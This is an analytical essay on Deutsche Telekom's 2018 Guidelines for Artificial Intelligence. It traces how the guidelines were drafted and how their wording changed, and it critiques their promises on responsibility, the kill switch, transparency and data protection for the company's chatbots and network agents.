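# Deutsche Telekom's 2018 Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence: content and drafting

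## How the guidelines were drafted and published

Deutsche Telekom's Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence are nine short statements about how the German telecommunications group intends to develop and use AI. The company published them in spring 2018 and described them as "self-binding", meaning that it adopted them as rules for itself, without a law or contract that lets outsiders enforce them. The fullest version is a bilingual booklet, Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*, which contains a foreword, an account of the guidelines' origins, a preamble, and all nine guidelines in English and German. These are the English titles, with the gist of each:

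1. **We are responsible.** Someone answers for every AI system and feature.
2. **We care.** AI systems follow the law and the company's own values.
3. **We put our customers first.** AI and customer data should be of use to customers.
4. **We are transparent.** Customers know when they are dealing with an AI and how the company uses their data.
5. **We are secure.** The company protects customer data and keeps track of who has access to it.
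6. **We set the grounds.** Analysis, evaluation and documentation underlie every system.
7. **We keep control.** The company can stop any AI system at any time, and it removes data that would bias one.
8. **We foster the cooperative model.** People and machines have different strengths and do best together.
9. **We share and enlighten.** The company spreads knowledge about AI, including its risks.

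Deutsche Telekom concedes in the booklet that the guidelines might seem "too plain and simple" for such a large subject, but it asks readers to take each one as a promise.

Deutsche Telekom is based in Bonn and is the parent of T-Mobile. By the end of 2018 its LTE (4G) mobile network covered more than 97 percent of the German population, according to *Aspect 3*, a chapter of its annual report for that year. Its use of AI at the time was modest. A chatbot called Tinka helped with customer service in Austria. According to the English text of the booklet, a second chatbot, Eliza, was about to do the same in Germany, though the German text says a digital assistant was already at work there. The company was preparing a smart speaker with a voice assistant, "Hello Magenta", and T-Systems, its IT services arm, used AI to help the German railway predict train punctuality. The foreword describes all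 such systems as "weak" AI, good at one narrow task. It describes "strong" AI, which could apply what it has learned to new situations and make decisions under uncertainty, as still far away. The guidelines predate general-purpose chatbots, so readers can expect rules for products like Tinka.

### The drafting

In the booklet's account, the idea came from self-driving cars, which raised the question of how much power a machine should have to decide in a critical situation. Telekom staff used a business trip to Israel to ask high-tech companies, universities and startups there what they thought about AI. They came back asking which ethical specifications a programmer should follow when writing an algorithm, and who sets them. "Our set of values" was not an adequate answer, since values differ between cultures. The booklet also describes a competition between a liberal-capitalist Silicon Valley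 and an authoritarian-communist China. In the English version, Europe "positions itself in this fight" on the basis of its own values, while in the German version it is looking for a role.

Manuela Mackert, Chief Compliance Officer since July 2010, turned this into a project. She ran Group Compliance Management, the department that makes sure the company follows the law and its own rules. Her background was in human resources, not technology. Ethisphere's *Deutsche Telekom*, a profile of her from her time in that post, gives a slightly different account of how the project began and doesn't mention Israel. In this version, Mackert visited the large data centres of American technology companies, talked to engineers there, and then taught herself about machine learning. Inside Telekom, she found that various units were already working with AI and that nobody was coordinating them. The two accounts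 are compatible, and a Deutsche Telekom web page from May 2018 mentions discussions in Germany, the United States and Israel together.

According to that page, Mackert and her team contacted all the units that used AI or helped to develop and design it, and asked them to work out a policy on digital ethics, Telekom's name for its work on what is right in the development and use of digital technology. They did this in a series of workshops with specialists from Technology and Innovation, the Telekom Innovation Laboratories, the Telekom Design Gallery, IT security, data protection, finance, customer service, procurement and the unit that deals with partner companies. The May 2018 page adds T-Systems. Neither list includes the works council or any other employee representative, but the booklet's list ends in "etc.", so their absence from it is weak evidence that they did not take part.

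Within the company, the Data Privacy Advisory Council (*Datenschutzbeirat*) and the Board of Management also had a say. The council is a panel of outside experts from politics, science, business and independent organisations that has advised the Board since 2009. The English booklet calls it "our data security adviser", which misleadingly suggests one person with a technical job.

Outside the company, Telekom spoke with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Stanford University, the Allen Institute, OpenAI (then a non-profit research company, which the booklet associates with Elon Musk) and the Partnership on AI, a consortium that works on good practice for AI. It is unclear what these talks contributed. The May 2018 page describes them as part of the effort to make sure that the technology does good. According to the booklet, Telekom staff went to the same kind of partners to discuss digital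 ethics and present guidelines that already existed. Ethisphere's profile reports that Mackert asked the American companies what hurdles and failures they had met and how they had adapted, and that Telekom's voice assistant team learned from their mistakes. None of these sources traces a specific guideline to any of the partners, and the list of names is weak evidence that they shaped the text.

Sources also differ on how much of the work was Mackert's own. Her speaker biography for the Rise of AI conference calls her the "creator" of the guidelines, working with a multi-disciplinary team. Ethisphere more cautiously describes her as "significantly involved". Deutsche Telekom's annual report credits no individual and places the work under Group Compliance Management. All three accounts are consistent with a department head who started the project, convened the experts and kept control of the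 drafting.

### Why compliance and not the engineers

Ethisphere asked Mackert why a compliance department should steer this rather than the people who build the products. She answered that the company has to protect employees and consumers, and that business people think about costs or technical aspects but "cannot calculate values". She added, however, that avoided reputational damage and liability can be calculated. On this view, compliance puts the interests of customers, employees and regulators into terms that a product manager has to take seriously.

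A product team under pressure to ship is badly placed to judge its own product, and compliance was already part of the company's procedures. Mackert could add ethical questions to reviews that every IT product already had to pass. She preferred this to setting up a new ethics committee, as she had seen American companies do, because she expected a committee to cause friction in an already large bureaucracy.

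The second half of her answer is in tension with the first, though. Reputational damage and liability harm Deutsche Telekom, and they usually, but not always, accompany harm to customers. A legal and profitable AI system could treat some customers slightly worse in a way none of them will ever notice. It would create no liability or scandal, so the calculation Mackert describes would not reveal the problem, even though an ethics guideline is meant for just this sort of case. A compliance department is also not independent of the company it monitors. Mackert's successor reports to the executive in charge of Law & Integrity, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Marie von der Groeben will become Chief Compliance Officer*.

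Engineers would have a different complaint, that lawyers can't tell whether the technical promises they write are true unless they know the system. Several of the nine guidelines make such promises, including that the company can stop any system at any time and that it takes care to prevent "black boxes", systems whose output can be seen but whose process cannot be followed. The workshops partly meet this objection, since technical units took part. Mackert's argument seems good on who should call the meeting, but much weaker on who should decide whether a system passes.

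### From the April presentation to the poster

Deutsche Telekom first presented the guidelines publicly on 10 April 2018, to the *Expertenkreis Digitale Verantwortung*, an expert circle on digital responsibility. The booklet's English text calls the audience "a representative group of the civil society", but its garbled guest list seems to describe a science fiction author as also "head of a politics division". The German text lists the guests in pairs who talked with each other: the startup founder and the museum director, the professor and the pupil, the science fiction author and a head of section, and the federal minister for family affairs and the teacher. The guests were varied but hand-picked, so "representative" is an overstatement. The booklet says Telekom "took to heart" their advice, but it gives no example of a sentence that changed as a result, and by its own account the guidelines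 were finished enough to present when the meeting began.

Deutsche Telekom published the guidelines on its website in May 2018. Verena Fulde's page on that site, *AI Guidelines*, gives them in a short form, with a one-word label, a title and about a sentence for each. Beside each guideline was a picture of a small robot doing the opposite of what the guideline requires. A 2019 poster makes the contrast explicit with the line "At Telekom we do different". The pictures are a friendly way to present a compliance document, but someone who sees them without the caption could easily mistake the misbehaviour for the rule.

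The booklet came after the first web pages. Its file name suggests a date of October 2018, which fits its statement that Deutsche Telekom had "recently" joined the Partnership on AI. The consortium announced the company as one of 18 new members on 1 August 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). Mackert later sat on the consortium's working group on AI, labour and the economy.

Marie von der Groeben and Stefan Kohn signed the introductory text that precedes the preamble, but their signatures do not fit the October 2018 date. Von der Groeben, a lawyer, was still working for the truck maker TRATON then. She later succeeded Mackert as Telekom's Chief Compliance Officer, an appointment Compliance Week (2021) reported in July 2021. Somebody therefore changed the signatures in or after 2021 and left the rest of the text as it was, including the statement that Eliza would arrive soon. Mackert's name was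 probably there before, though this is a guess. The booklet gives no job title for Kohn. Von der Groeben's signature makes her responsible for the guidelines as Mackert's successor, but she should not be counted among the people who drafted them.

The web pages have changed more than the booklet, and anyone who quotes them should know it. The page that now carries the May 2018 text, Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, has different English from the older page by Fulde. Set beside the booklet, the new titles turn out to be close translations of the German ones:

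| Booklet, English | Booklet, German (literal sense) | Later web page |
|---|---|---|
| We are responsible | Wir übernehmen Verantwortung (we take responsibility) | We take responsibility |
| We are secure | Wir bieten Sicherheit (we offer security) | We provide security |
| We set the grounds | Wir legen das Fundament (we lay the foundation) | We lay the foundation |
| We keep control | Wir behalten den Überblick (we keep the overview) | We maintain oversight |
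| We share and enlighten | Wir teilen und erklären (we share and explain) | We share and explain |

Someone most likely translated the German again. Most of the differences are harmless. "Oversight" is weaker than "control", but the German text used the weaker word from the start. The ninth guideline's one-word label changed from "Illustrative" on the older page to "Explainable" on the later one. The new label is misleading because the guideline is about education, while in AI research "explainable" describes a system whose reasoning people can follow. Another version of Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* correctly uses "Explanatory".

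The word for the guidelines' status has also changed, from "self-binding" to "self-imposed" on one version of the page and "binding" on the other. The company rewrote its longer explanatory page too. Deutsche Telekom's *Why artificial intelligence needs ethical “guide rails”* mentions Mackert and her approach to the units. The rewritten version, Deutsche Telekom's *Artificial intelligence is more than a technology*, omits both but still refers to the "upcoming Smart Speaker". The booklet is the safer source for quoting the 2018 wording.

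### "One of the first"

On the May 2018 page, Deutsche Telekom takes pride in being "one of the first" companies in the world to adopt "self-binding" rules for AI. It has repeated the claim ever since, most recently in *A look at our fields of action*. "One of the first" is imprecise, but the claim can be checked against the dates when other companies adopted such rules.

Deutsche Telekom was early compared with its peers. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, a few weeks after Telekom. SAP, Germany's largest software company, followed in September. The German internet industry association eco dated its *Guidelines for the Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) 17 September. Telefónica Deutschland, a direct competitor in the German mobile market, published its six principles in *Focused on People* (2019) the following February.

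The claim looks weaker against the American companies as a group. Microsoft had set out six principles for AI in its book *The Future Computed* in January 2018. Mackert's own story also counts against a strong reading of the claim, because she went to the American companies to learn from those who, in Ethisphere's words, "had gone before". They already had ethics committees in their product reviews, which she examined and decided against. The claim could still hold if "self-binding" means a finished set of rules that a company formally adopts for its own staff. It would be fairer to say that Deutsche Telekom was among the first large companies in Germany to publish AI principles, and probably among the first telecommunications companies anywhere. The German foreword is closer to this than the website is. It describes the company as acting "at an early point in Germany", which the English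 version inflates to "at the forefront of the discussion".

### The Alliance for Digital Ethics

The booklet announces an "Alliance for Digital Ethics", an association of German technology companies, national federations and institutes that would promote debate about ethics in AI. The Alliance "is being established" according to the English text, but is in the planning phase according to the German one.

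No evidence has turned up that anyone founded the Alliance. Deutsche Telekom's *List of Activities*, an alphabetical list of the company's projects, has no entry for it under A, though the list is detailed enough to include a children's activity book on cybercrime. The company's later overview of its work on digital ethics doesn't list the Alliance either, though it includes several industry associations and the European Commission's AI Pact, which the company joined in September 2024.

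Two other efforts partly filled the gap. Telekom joined the Corporate Digital Responsibility initiative of Katarina Barley, a former federal minister of justice, together with SAP, Telefónica Deutschland, the household appliance maker Miele, the retailer Otto and the newspaper *Die Zeit*. The initiative brought companies from different industries together to work towards a voluntary commitment, much as the Alliance might have done, but a minister had prompted it. On 22 March 2019, Telekom also opened a Forum for Digital Ethics in Berlin. Verena Fulde, in *Deutsche Telekom launches Forum for Digital Ethics*, describes a place for workshops and events, with exhibits such as the talking doll Hello Barbie, where citizens could raise concerns about AI and Telekom would pass them on to product managers and politicians. The Forum was Telekom's own venue, however, and did not require other companies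 to commit to anything.

### AI as a neutral tool

Nearly every version of the text presents AI as a neutral tool and holds that it is up to people to decide what to use it for. The booklet's account of the guidelines' origins states that AI "as a technology itself is neutral", and the web pages call this the "basic idea" behind the guidelines. The preamble builds on it, adding that technology should support people and that AI should extend human abilities, not lessen them.

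If the tool is neutral, the people who use it deserve the praise and blame for what happens, and nobody at Telekom can excuse a bad outcome by blaming the algorithm. The first guideline, on responsibility, follows from this idea.

As a description of AI systems, however, it is doubtful. Unlike a hammer, a system that learns from data comes out of development already better at some things, and for some people, than others, because its makers chose the examples it learned from and the measure of success. Before release, Telekom's Magenta voice assistant responded better to men's voices than to those of women or children, according to a profile by Ethisphere, and the team fixed it. The profile does not give the cause, but a common one in speech recognition is training material with too many recordings of men. Whatever the cause, the disparity was already in the product and did not result from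 anyone using it badly.

A defender could answer that the sentence is about AI "as a technology", in the abstract, and not about a particular assistant. The web pages allow this reading, since they describe AI as "initially" just a tool. But then the premise is true only of AI that nobody has built yet, and a developer can't apply it to an actual system.

The guidelines do not depend on Telekom's claim that the technology is neutral. On the same page as that claim, Telekom lists algorithms' adoption of human prejudices among the problems that made a policy necessary, and under the seventh guideline the company removes data that lead to bias. Both make sense only if a system can be biased before anyone uses it. Dropping the claim would still leave people responsible, but it would move part of the responsibility back from the user to the designer and whoever chose the data, the people the workshops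 were for.

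## Responsibility, human control and people's work

### A name for every system

In Guideline 1 of the booklet, Deutsche Telekom writes that the "human always remains responsible" and promises to define who answers for which AI system or feature. It also promises to set conditions for working with partners and to know who is in charge of the systems they supply. The English text assigns duties to an "initiative or product owner", which could be a whole team. Deutsche Telekom's May 2018 web page was stricter and required a named person for every system and function "right from the start".

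Agreeing in advance on who is responsible is useful in a large company. Otherwise, if a chatbot quotes wrong prices, the department that uses it, the IT unit that runs it and the supplier that built it can each blame the other two. But this internal arrangement does not settle legal liability, which depends on law and contracts. It also gives customers no redress. If an automated check wrongly refuses someone a contract, that person needs a place to complain and someone there with the power to reverse the decision. Guideline 1 provides neither, and Telekom does not promise to tell customers who the responsible person is.

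In the German text, Telekom comes slightly closer to accepting blame. The English "We are in charge of our products and services" is *Wir tragen die Verantwortung* (we bear the responsibility) in the German. On partners' systems, though, the German is narrower. It says only that Telekom knows who on the partner's side bears the responsibility, not that Telekom bears it. According to Ethisphere, Telekom later extended the guidelines to its suppliers and built a testing tool to help them check AI products for bias and compliance with its principles. That should catch some faults early, but a customer still wouldn't know which company is responsible for the rest.

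Guideline 1 also does not specify what the responsible person must be able to do. Someone with no time to check a system and no authority to stop it would meet the requirement. Telekom has since addressed this problem in *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik*, a briefing for journalists at the Digital X event in Cologne in September 2026. The briefing deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software themselves. Telekom says that responsibility for an agent means deciding beforehand what it may do alone, when a person has to approve, and who can step in. The company also warns that someone who clicks through thousands of approvals a day may be in control only formally. This explains guideline 1 better than the booklet does. Oddly, the same briefing offers an interview with Marie von der Groeben on where "the responsibility of the tool" ends and the company's begins, although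 guideline 1 gives the tool no responsibility.

The short form has become vaguer. Fulde's page had a clear definition of who is responsible "for which AI system". On the current page, Deutsche Telekom has defined who is responsible "within our company" but does not mention individual systems. Neither version includes partners.

### Law, values and conventions

Under Guideline 2, AI systems must meet the same technical requirements as Telekom's other IT, such as security and robustness. They must also comply with the law, the company's Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct, ethical values, "societal conventions" and the rules that Telekom's employees follow. Software can't obey a law the way a person does, so the sensible reading is that Telekom will not let a system do what it would forbid an employee to do. For example, a rule against call-centre workers browsing customers' records without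 a work reason would also apply to an algorithm.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a model sets the deposit for new customers by how reliably their neighbours pay, and that the law permits this and competitors do it too. A woman who always pays on time then owes a higher deposit because of her street, which is hard to reconcile with ethical values. If guideline 2 is cumulative, a system has to meet every standard at once. That rule is workable but demanding, and under it Telekom must not use the model.

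Guideline 2 fails where one standard requires what another forbids, because it sets no order of priority and doesn't name anyone to decide. For example, a government might order a network operator to use AI to monitor traffic in a way that the operator's own code of conduct rules out. A guideline can't exempt the company from the law, so the company would have to comply or leave that business. The booklet's account of the drafting also raises the question of which culture's values should shape an algorithm, but Guideline 2 doesn't specify whose conventions count. This matters in practice for a group with customers in several countries.

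Telekom now gives its employees a short self-assessment, in *A look at our action areas*, that helps a little. Employees ask themselves whether a use of AI is legal and consistent with corporate values, and whether they are prepared to take full responsibility for it. They also ask whether they would regret the decision if it were in tomorrow's newspaper, and how they would act if it affected someone they care about. The last two questions would probably make a product manager hesitate over the deposit model. But they are more useful for spotting an awkward case than for resolving it, and two honest managers could answer them differently.

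The current web page omits the values and conventions, so the conflict has disappeared. Only the promise that Telekom's AI systems "comply with laws and regulations" remains, and the company would have to do this without any guideline. Legislators, rather than Telekom, expand what the promise covers when they expand the law. Since 2 August 2026, authorities have had further powers under the EU's AI Act to check compliance and penalise violations, with fines of up to 35 million euros.

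### Stopping, removing and resetting

Under Guideline 7, Telekom can stop or deactivate an AI system at any time, which the English booklet calls a "kill switch". Telekom also removes unsuitable data so that they do not bias the results, and it can "reset" a system to get rid of false or biased data. The booklet gives only one occasion for using the switch, which is when the data contain inconsistencies and Telekom would rather stop the system than carry on.

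All of this was plausible for a customer service chatbot in 2018, because staff could turn it off, take the calls themselves and correct its faulty answers. The three cases below are harder. They are thought experiments involving real systems, and no source reports that any of them has happened at Telekom.

Telekom has used AI agents in its German mobile network since November 2025. Its RAN Guardian Agent prepares the radio access network, the part that phones connect to, for large crowds. Geelen writes in a press release that one agent searches online directories and social media for public events, another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, and a third reallocates capacity or changes settings. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a later release by Geelen, reports that the system started more than 100 corrective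 actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During Carnival in February 2026, the system checked 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five that reached peak load.

If the system starts making bad changes during a parade, Telekom can presumably switch it off at once, but that only prevents further changes. Somebody still has to restore the settings it altered, and engineers have to take over work that used to take hours and now takes about a minute. (The earlier release says about an hour and a few minutes.) With five sites affected, this would be a nuisance. But Telekom is also preparing a broader system called MINDR, meant to diagnose and repair faults across the whole network. The more a network depends on such a system, the more harm a sudden stop can do, including to emergency calls. A kill switch therefore needs a safe state for the network to return to and people who still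 know how to run it by hand, and Guideline 7 includes neither.

In its September 2026 briefing on ethics, Deutsche Telekom gives the example of an agent that analyses a network fault and recommends a remedy. Critical configuration changes need extra approval. The approval step makes it less likely that anyone will need the switch, but it doesn't make the switch safer to use.

Deleting data works well when a system looks up its answers in a database, but less well when a model has learned from the data, because training adjusts the model's internal values to fit its examples and those values remain after the examples are deleted. Similarly, if a shop calculates that its customers spend 40 euros on average and then throws away one receipt, the recorded average stays at 40 until someone recalculates it. For a large model, recalculating can mean retraining it without the deleted record, at considerable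 expense.

A reset could mean going back to an earlier saved version. That helps if Telekom kept one from before the bad data arrived, but the model would lose anything useful it has learned since. If the bad data were part of the original training, there is no clean version to restore. Deletion also doesn't fix missing data. A speech system trained on too few recordings of women, as Telekom's voice assistant may have been, needs more of them. The English text is better on this point because it commits Telekom to "diverse and appropriate" data, while the German requires only a suitable data basis (*geeignete Datengrundlage*).

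The RAN Guardian Agent uses Gemini 2.5, a model hosted by Google. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said at Digital X that the company had recently bought 120,000 ChatGPT licences, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI-Agenten*, a second briefing from the event. Telekom can stop using either model by cutting the connection, and it can delete the documents it has supplied to its own applications, but it can't remove a record from Google's training data or return Gemini to an earlier state.

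Telekom can fully keep guideline 7 in this case only if "our AI systems" means the application it has built around the model, including its data sources and access rights. The company can stop, clean and reset that application. If the phrase also covers the model itself, Telekom can keep only the promise to stop, and only for its own use of the model. A customer who hears that the company removes biased data from its AI will probably assume the wider meaning.

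### From "kill switch" to "intervene"

Telekom has worded guideline 7 in at least seven ways. The most recent version with a date is in *Why trust is decisive for the success of Artificial Intelligence* (Wisselink, 2025). Wisselink, a product manager for AI at T-Systems, lists the nine guidelines and says they are still exemplary.

| Version | Title or claim | What Telekom can do |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet, English | We keep control | Deactivate and stop systems at any time ("kill switch") |
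| Booklet, German | *Wir behalten den Überblick* (we keep the overview) | Halt systems or switch them off at any time (*Not-Aus-Schalter*, emergency off switch) |
| Web page of May 2018 | "Full control" | Stop systems or switch them off at any time |
| Short form, older page | We maintain control | "Continuous readiness to interfere" to prevent or reduce damage |
| Web page, rewritten | We stay in control | Intervene, ready at all times, to prevent or reduce harm |
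| Short form, current page | We maintain oversight | Intervene at any time to prevent harm |
| Wisselink | We maintain an overview | Intervene at any time to avert damage |

The German and English versions differ less than their titles suggest. The German title refers to having an overview, which is weaker than having control, but the text below it includes the same off switch as the English. *Not-Aus-Schalter* is the ordinary German word for a machine's emergency stop and sounds less dramatic than "kill switch".

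The difference between stopping and intervening is larger. Intervening can mean limiting what a system may do, correcting one decision or handing a task to a person, and in the network example any of these might be wiser than shutting the system down. "Intervene" is also a looser term, since a company that can only slow a system down can still intervene in it but can't claim to have a kill switch. The newer versions also say that the purpose of intervening is to prevent harm, while the booklet simply describes an ability to stop "at any time". Somebody therefore has to decide that harm is likely before the promise applies, and Telekom does not specify who.

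The dates don't quite support reading the table as a gradual retreat from the stronger wording. The older short form may well be as old as the booklet, in which case "readiness to interfere" began as a loose summary. The explanatory web page is better evidence of a retreat, because Deutsche Telekom replaced its wording about stopping and switching off. The booklet still includes the kill switch, although its imprint records an edit on 24 April 2026. No source found explains why the wording changed, or which version prevails if they conflict. A reader may reasonably hold the company to the booklet's stronger promise, since the booklet is the fullest text and Telekom still maintains it.

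### The fear of being outsmarted

Guideline 8 opens with the "widespread fear" that machines will outsmart human intelligence. Telekom "think[s] differently" and argues that people have inspiration, intuition, sense making and empathy, while AI has data recall, processing speed and analysis, and that the two together make better decisions than either could alone. In the German version, the third human strength is *Sinneswahrnehmung*, or sensory perception. This is probably a mistranslation of "sense making", since sensory perception is an odd strength to reserve for people when Telekom sells devices with microphones.

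Even in 2018, the list of what people do better than machines was a weak answer to the fear of being outsmarted by them, because that fear is about what machines will be able to do later. The booklet's foreword covers the fear more seriously. It says that strong AI could lead to a "positive or a negative extreme" and raises the question of whether anyone will be able to control the software.

By late 2026 the list is outdated, as Telekom's own network shows. Employees used to find out from scattered online notices that a parade was coming, estimate how many people would attend and work out what that meant for the antennas. This is sense making by any ordinary definition. "The entire workflow has been automated," said Rodrigo Diehl, the head of Telekom's German business, in the briefing on agents. Roman Howe of the AI company Anthropic said at the same event that much of the work people give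 AI demands less than the models can do. Anthropic sells such models, but the parade example supports the claim.

A trained model produces something close to intuition, in the sense of a quick judgement from experience that one can't fully explain. Empathy distinguishes people from machines more clearly, though only in part. A chatbot can write a patient and kind reply to an angry customer, and whether it feels anything is an open question. Some customers will still want another person to understand them. That preference is a good reason to keep people in customer service, and it would remain one even if the machine gave better answers.

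The best defence of guideline 8 is that its "people first approach" doesn't depend on the list of strengths, because whose interests come first doesn't depend on who is cleverer. Deutsche Telekom's current page keeps the principle but no longer includes the list.

Guideline 8 does not commit the company to reserving any task or decision for a person. Its main verbs are "believe", "know" and "recognize". Diehl pointed out that an employee had designed and built the event workflow, and Höttges expects the largest productivity gains when one person manages many agents. Both arrangements count as cooperation between people and machines under the guideline, as would almost any other in a company that still has employees.

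### Education, and the jobs left out

Guideline 9 commits Telekom to sharing its knowledge of AI, including the risks, with customers, other companies, policymakers and schools. Telekom wants to counter both the demonisation of progress and blind trust in it, and to start with its own employees. The guideline doesn't specify how many people to reach, which subjects to cover or by when, so Telekom could meet it by doing very little.

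Deutsche Telekom lists work on digital media literacy and a pilot project that supplies classrooms with sets of iPads and training. The same list includes consulting on digital ethics, with an AI certification seal, and sales training that presents an ethical mindset as a source of "lasting competitive advantages". Teaching for profit can still be good teaching, but a company that sells AI has an interest in how the people it teaches see the technology, and the only safeguard against that in guideline 9 is the promise not to neglect the risks. According to the briefing on ethics, staff training ranges from the basics and the AI Act to practical skills. Telekom needs this training because it has 120,000 ChatGPT licences to hand out and its chief executive wants staff to build their own agents.

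The guideline justifies all this education by the effect of AI on work, which the English and German texts describe differently. The English sentence is missing a word: "Jobs will be reshaped, rather replaced by AI." Most readers will supply "than" and conclude that AI will not replace jobs. But in the German, jobs *werden umgestaltet und ggf. durch KI ersetzt* (will be reshaped and, where applicable, replaced by AI). The German is grammatical and fits the preceding sentence, on the automation of many human tasks, so it is the safer guide to what Telekom meant. A few lines later, the English text expresses the hope that people can take over new jobs, while the German expresses the larger hope that new jobs can come into being.

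Neither sentence covers Telekom's own workforce, because a note at the end of the preamble excludes it. In the German version, the effect of AI on jobs at Deutsche Telekom, whether it enriches the work or makes it more efficient, "is not the subject of these guidelines". The English version is less clear, referring to effects on "the job market and tasks within Deutsche Telekom". Telekom therefore promises employees training under guideline 9 but does not promise that the jobs they train for will exist.

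A company may reasonably settle such questions with its works council rather than in an ethics booklet, but the excluded matter is large. Telekom expects AI to lower its costs by 1.1 billion euros in 2027 and by 2.5 billion in 2030, compared with 2023, according to trend's *Deutsche Telekom will durch KI Milliarden sparen* (2026). These figures leave out what the company spends on AI, and the 2027 figure covers only business outside the United States, as Hesse (2026) notes in *Telekom setzt auf KI*. The savings can also come from energy, purchasing or unfilled vacancies rather than job cuts, and Telekom's announcement as reported there gives no number of jobs. Still, greater efficiency is one of the two effects that the preamble's note excludes. For an employee who wonders what the savings mean for her, a better starting point is the later AI manifesto, in which Deutsche Telekom and its Group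 Works Council supplemented the guidelines with principles for AI systems at work.

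## Customer benefit, transparency and data

Guidelines 3 to 6 cover what Telekom may use customers' data for, what it tells customers, how it protects their data, and how it examines an AI system before customers encounter it. Much of this was about to become binding law when Telekom published the guidelines.

### Who decides what benefits a customer

Under guideline 3, any collection or use of customer data should "serve a useful purpose towards our customers". Deutsche Telekom applies this to systems that run in the background as well as those customers deal with directly. Where AI or customer data can help it serve customers, the company will "embrace this opportunity".

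The guideline rules out uses of data that help only Telekom and encourages any use that Telekom believes customers would want. Telekom makes the judgement in both cases. The guideline contains no test of benefit and doesn't require anyone to ask the customers concerned. The German text on putting the guidelines into practice mentions *Kundenworkshops* (customer workshops), which suggests that customers take part in improving products, but the English text mentions only workshops "to improve products for our customers".

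Most commercial uses of data help both the company and the customer, and these are the hard cases. Suppose that software detects that a customer runs out of mobile data every month and offers him a larger tariff for five euros more. He accepts and is glad of it. The same software could also detect that his neighbour uses a tenth of her allowance. A smaller tariff would benefit her just as clearly, but it would cost Telekom money. Guideline 3 permits the first offer but doesn't require the second. If Telekom only ever made offers of the first kind, each one would comply with the guideline, although the company would be acting only on the customer benefits that earn it money. A useful check on any such system is whether it ever recommends the cheaper product.

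Telekom could also be sincere and still misjudge what people want. The BigBrotherAwards, a German negative prize for privacy offenders, have raised this worry about the company. Their *Technology Paternalism* lists Telekom's AI phone without apps among its examples, alongside Google's ambition to give users a single right answer. A phone that chooses services for its owner may well simplify her life, as guideline 3 promises, but she would see less of the services it did not choose.

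### Three meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" appears in guidelines 4 and 6, and Telekom's texts use the idea for three different things:

- telling customers that they are dealing with an AI (guideline 4)
- telling customers how the company uses their data (guideline 4)
- making a system's results understandable (guideline 6 and the booklet's introduction)

A company can label its chatbot clearly without saying who reads the chats, and neither piece of information would help a customer understand why the chatbot refused her a refund.

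The English text requires that it be "obvious" to customers that they are interacting with an AI, and "in no case" will Telekom hide it, so a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. This was easy to honour in 2018 with Tinka, a chatbot in a text window. It takes more care on the telephone, because callers can't see a label and the voice has to identify itself as an AI at the start. Telekom planned to use "realistic-sounding AI voices" from the audio company ElevenLabs for its calls, according to The Decoder's *Deutsche Telekom puts Elevenlabs AI on the phone to handle customer calls*. Telekom's AI chief, Kartik Sheth, told Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*, that AI agents are now replacing the company's phone menus and that the share of calls handled without a human rises every month.

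Guideline 4 promises disclosure only when customers "interact" with an AI. If software scores an application for a phone contract and a shop assistant reads out the result, the customer has dealt only with a person, so the guideline doesn't oblige Telekom to mention the software. The promise therefore doesn't cover a contract refused in this way, which matters more to most people than a chat about router settings.

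The booklet's introduction also states that everyone must be able to decide freely when to do without AI, but none of the nine guidelines repeats this. Telekom could tell every caller that they were talking to a machine, never offer them a person, and still comply with guideline 4.

Telekom promises to make clear "how and to which extent" customers can choose what happens to their data, but does not promise them a choice. Where they have none, the company can comply by saying so. In practice, the information is in privacy notices. The voice control notice from Magenta Telekom (2026), the group's Austrian subsidiary, is meant to explain which data it collects, how it uses them and what options users have. The contract notice from Telekom Deutschland (2026) refers German customers to a general notice and to separate ones for extras such as television and Wi-Fi hotspots. Each notice may be accurate,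 but customers who want a full account have to combine them. Since 2014, Telekom has also published a yearly report on what it discloses to security agencies in Germany, a use of data that few customers would otherwise hear about.

Telekom commits least firmly to making results understandable. Guideline 6 describes its systems as "transparent, auditable, fair, and fully documented", but an auditor can check a system that customers can't follow. The German uses *nachvollziehbar*, roughly "possible to follow", without specifying by whom. Only the introduction, which is not one of the rules, addresses the person affected. It states that results that have an impact on people "must be comprehensible", and the German adds *für ihn* ("to him").

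This is a pity, because customers seem to care about it. Deutsche Telekom's September 2026 briefing on ethics cites a YouGov survey for the subsidiary Telekom MMS, in which 45 percent of consumers wanted to be able to follow AI agents' decisions. The briefing extends transparency to agents by requiring a company to be able to trace which agent acted, in which situation and with what permissions. This record is mainly for the company's own use, though it could help staff answer a customer's complaint.

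### What data protection law already required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became binding on 25 May 2018, the same month Telekom published its guidelines online. The company had had two years to prepare, and its Group Privacy unit had drawn up rules on matters such as what a customer's consent must contain and how to delete data on request, according to Deutsche Telekom's annual report. The company therefore knew what the law would require for customer data when it drafted the guidelines that spring.

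| Guideline | What the GDPR demanded in 2018 | What the guideline adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3: use customer data for customers' benefit | No such duty; a company may rely on its own legitimate interests, including marketing | A benefit to customers, as Telekom judges it |
| 4: disclose AI | No general duty | The disclosure itself |
| 4: explain data use and choices | A detailed duty to inform people of purposes, recipients and rights | Very little |
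| 5: process data only on a legal basis | The same | Nothing |
| 5: limit uses and control access | The same in substance | Perhaps a stricter limit, in English only |
| 6: analyse impact, build in privacy | Data protection by design; an impact assessment where the risk is high | Analysis of harms other than to privacy |
| 6: prevent black boxes | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions | Care in designing all of Telekom's own AI systems |

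Guideline 5 is almost entirely a promise to obey the law. Its English version reads "We never process privacy-relevant data without legal permission", but the German word is *Rechtsgrundlage*, a legal basis. Consent is only one of the six legal bases that the GDPR recognises, though "permission" could suggest that Telekom always asks first. Telekom does rely on consent for its chatbot Frag Magenta, whose privacy notice cites the GDPR article on consent for the transfer of chats and, if the customer has logged in, her customer data. Telekom processes ordinary contract data on the basis that it needs them to fulfil the contract, so it doesn't have to ask separately.

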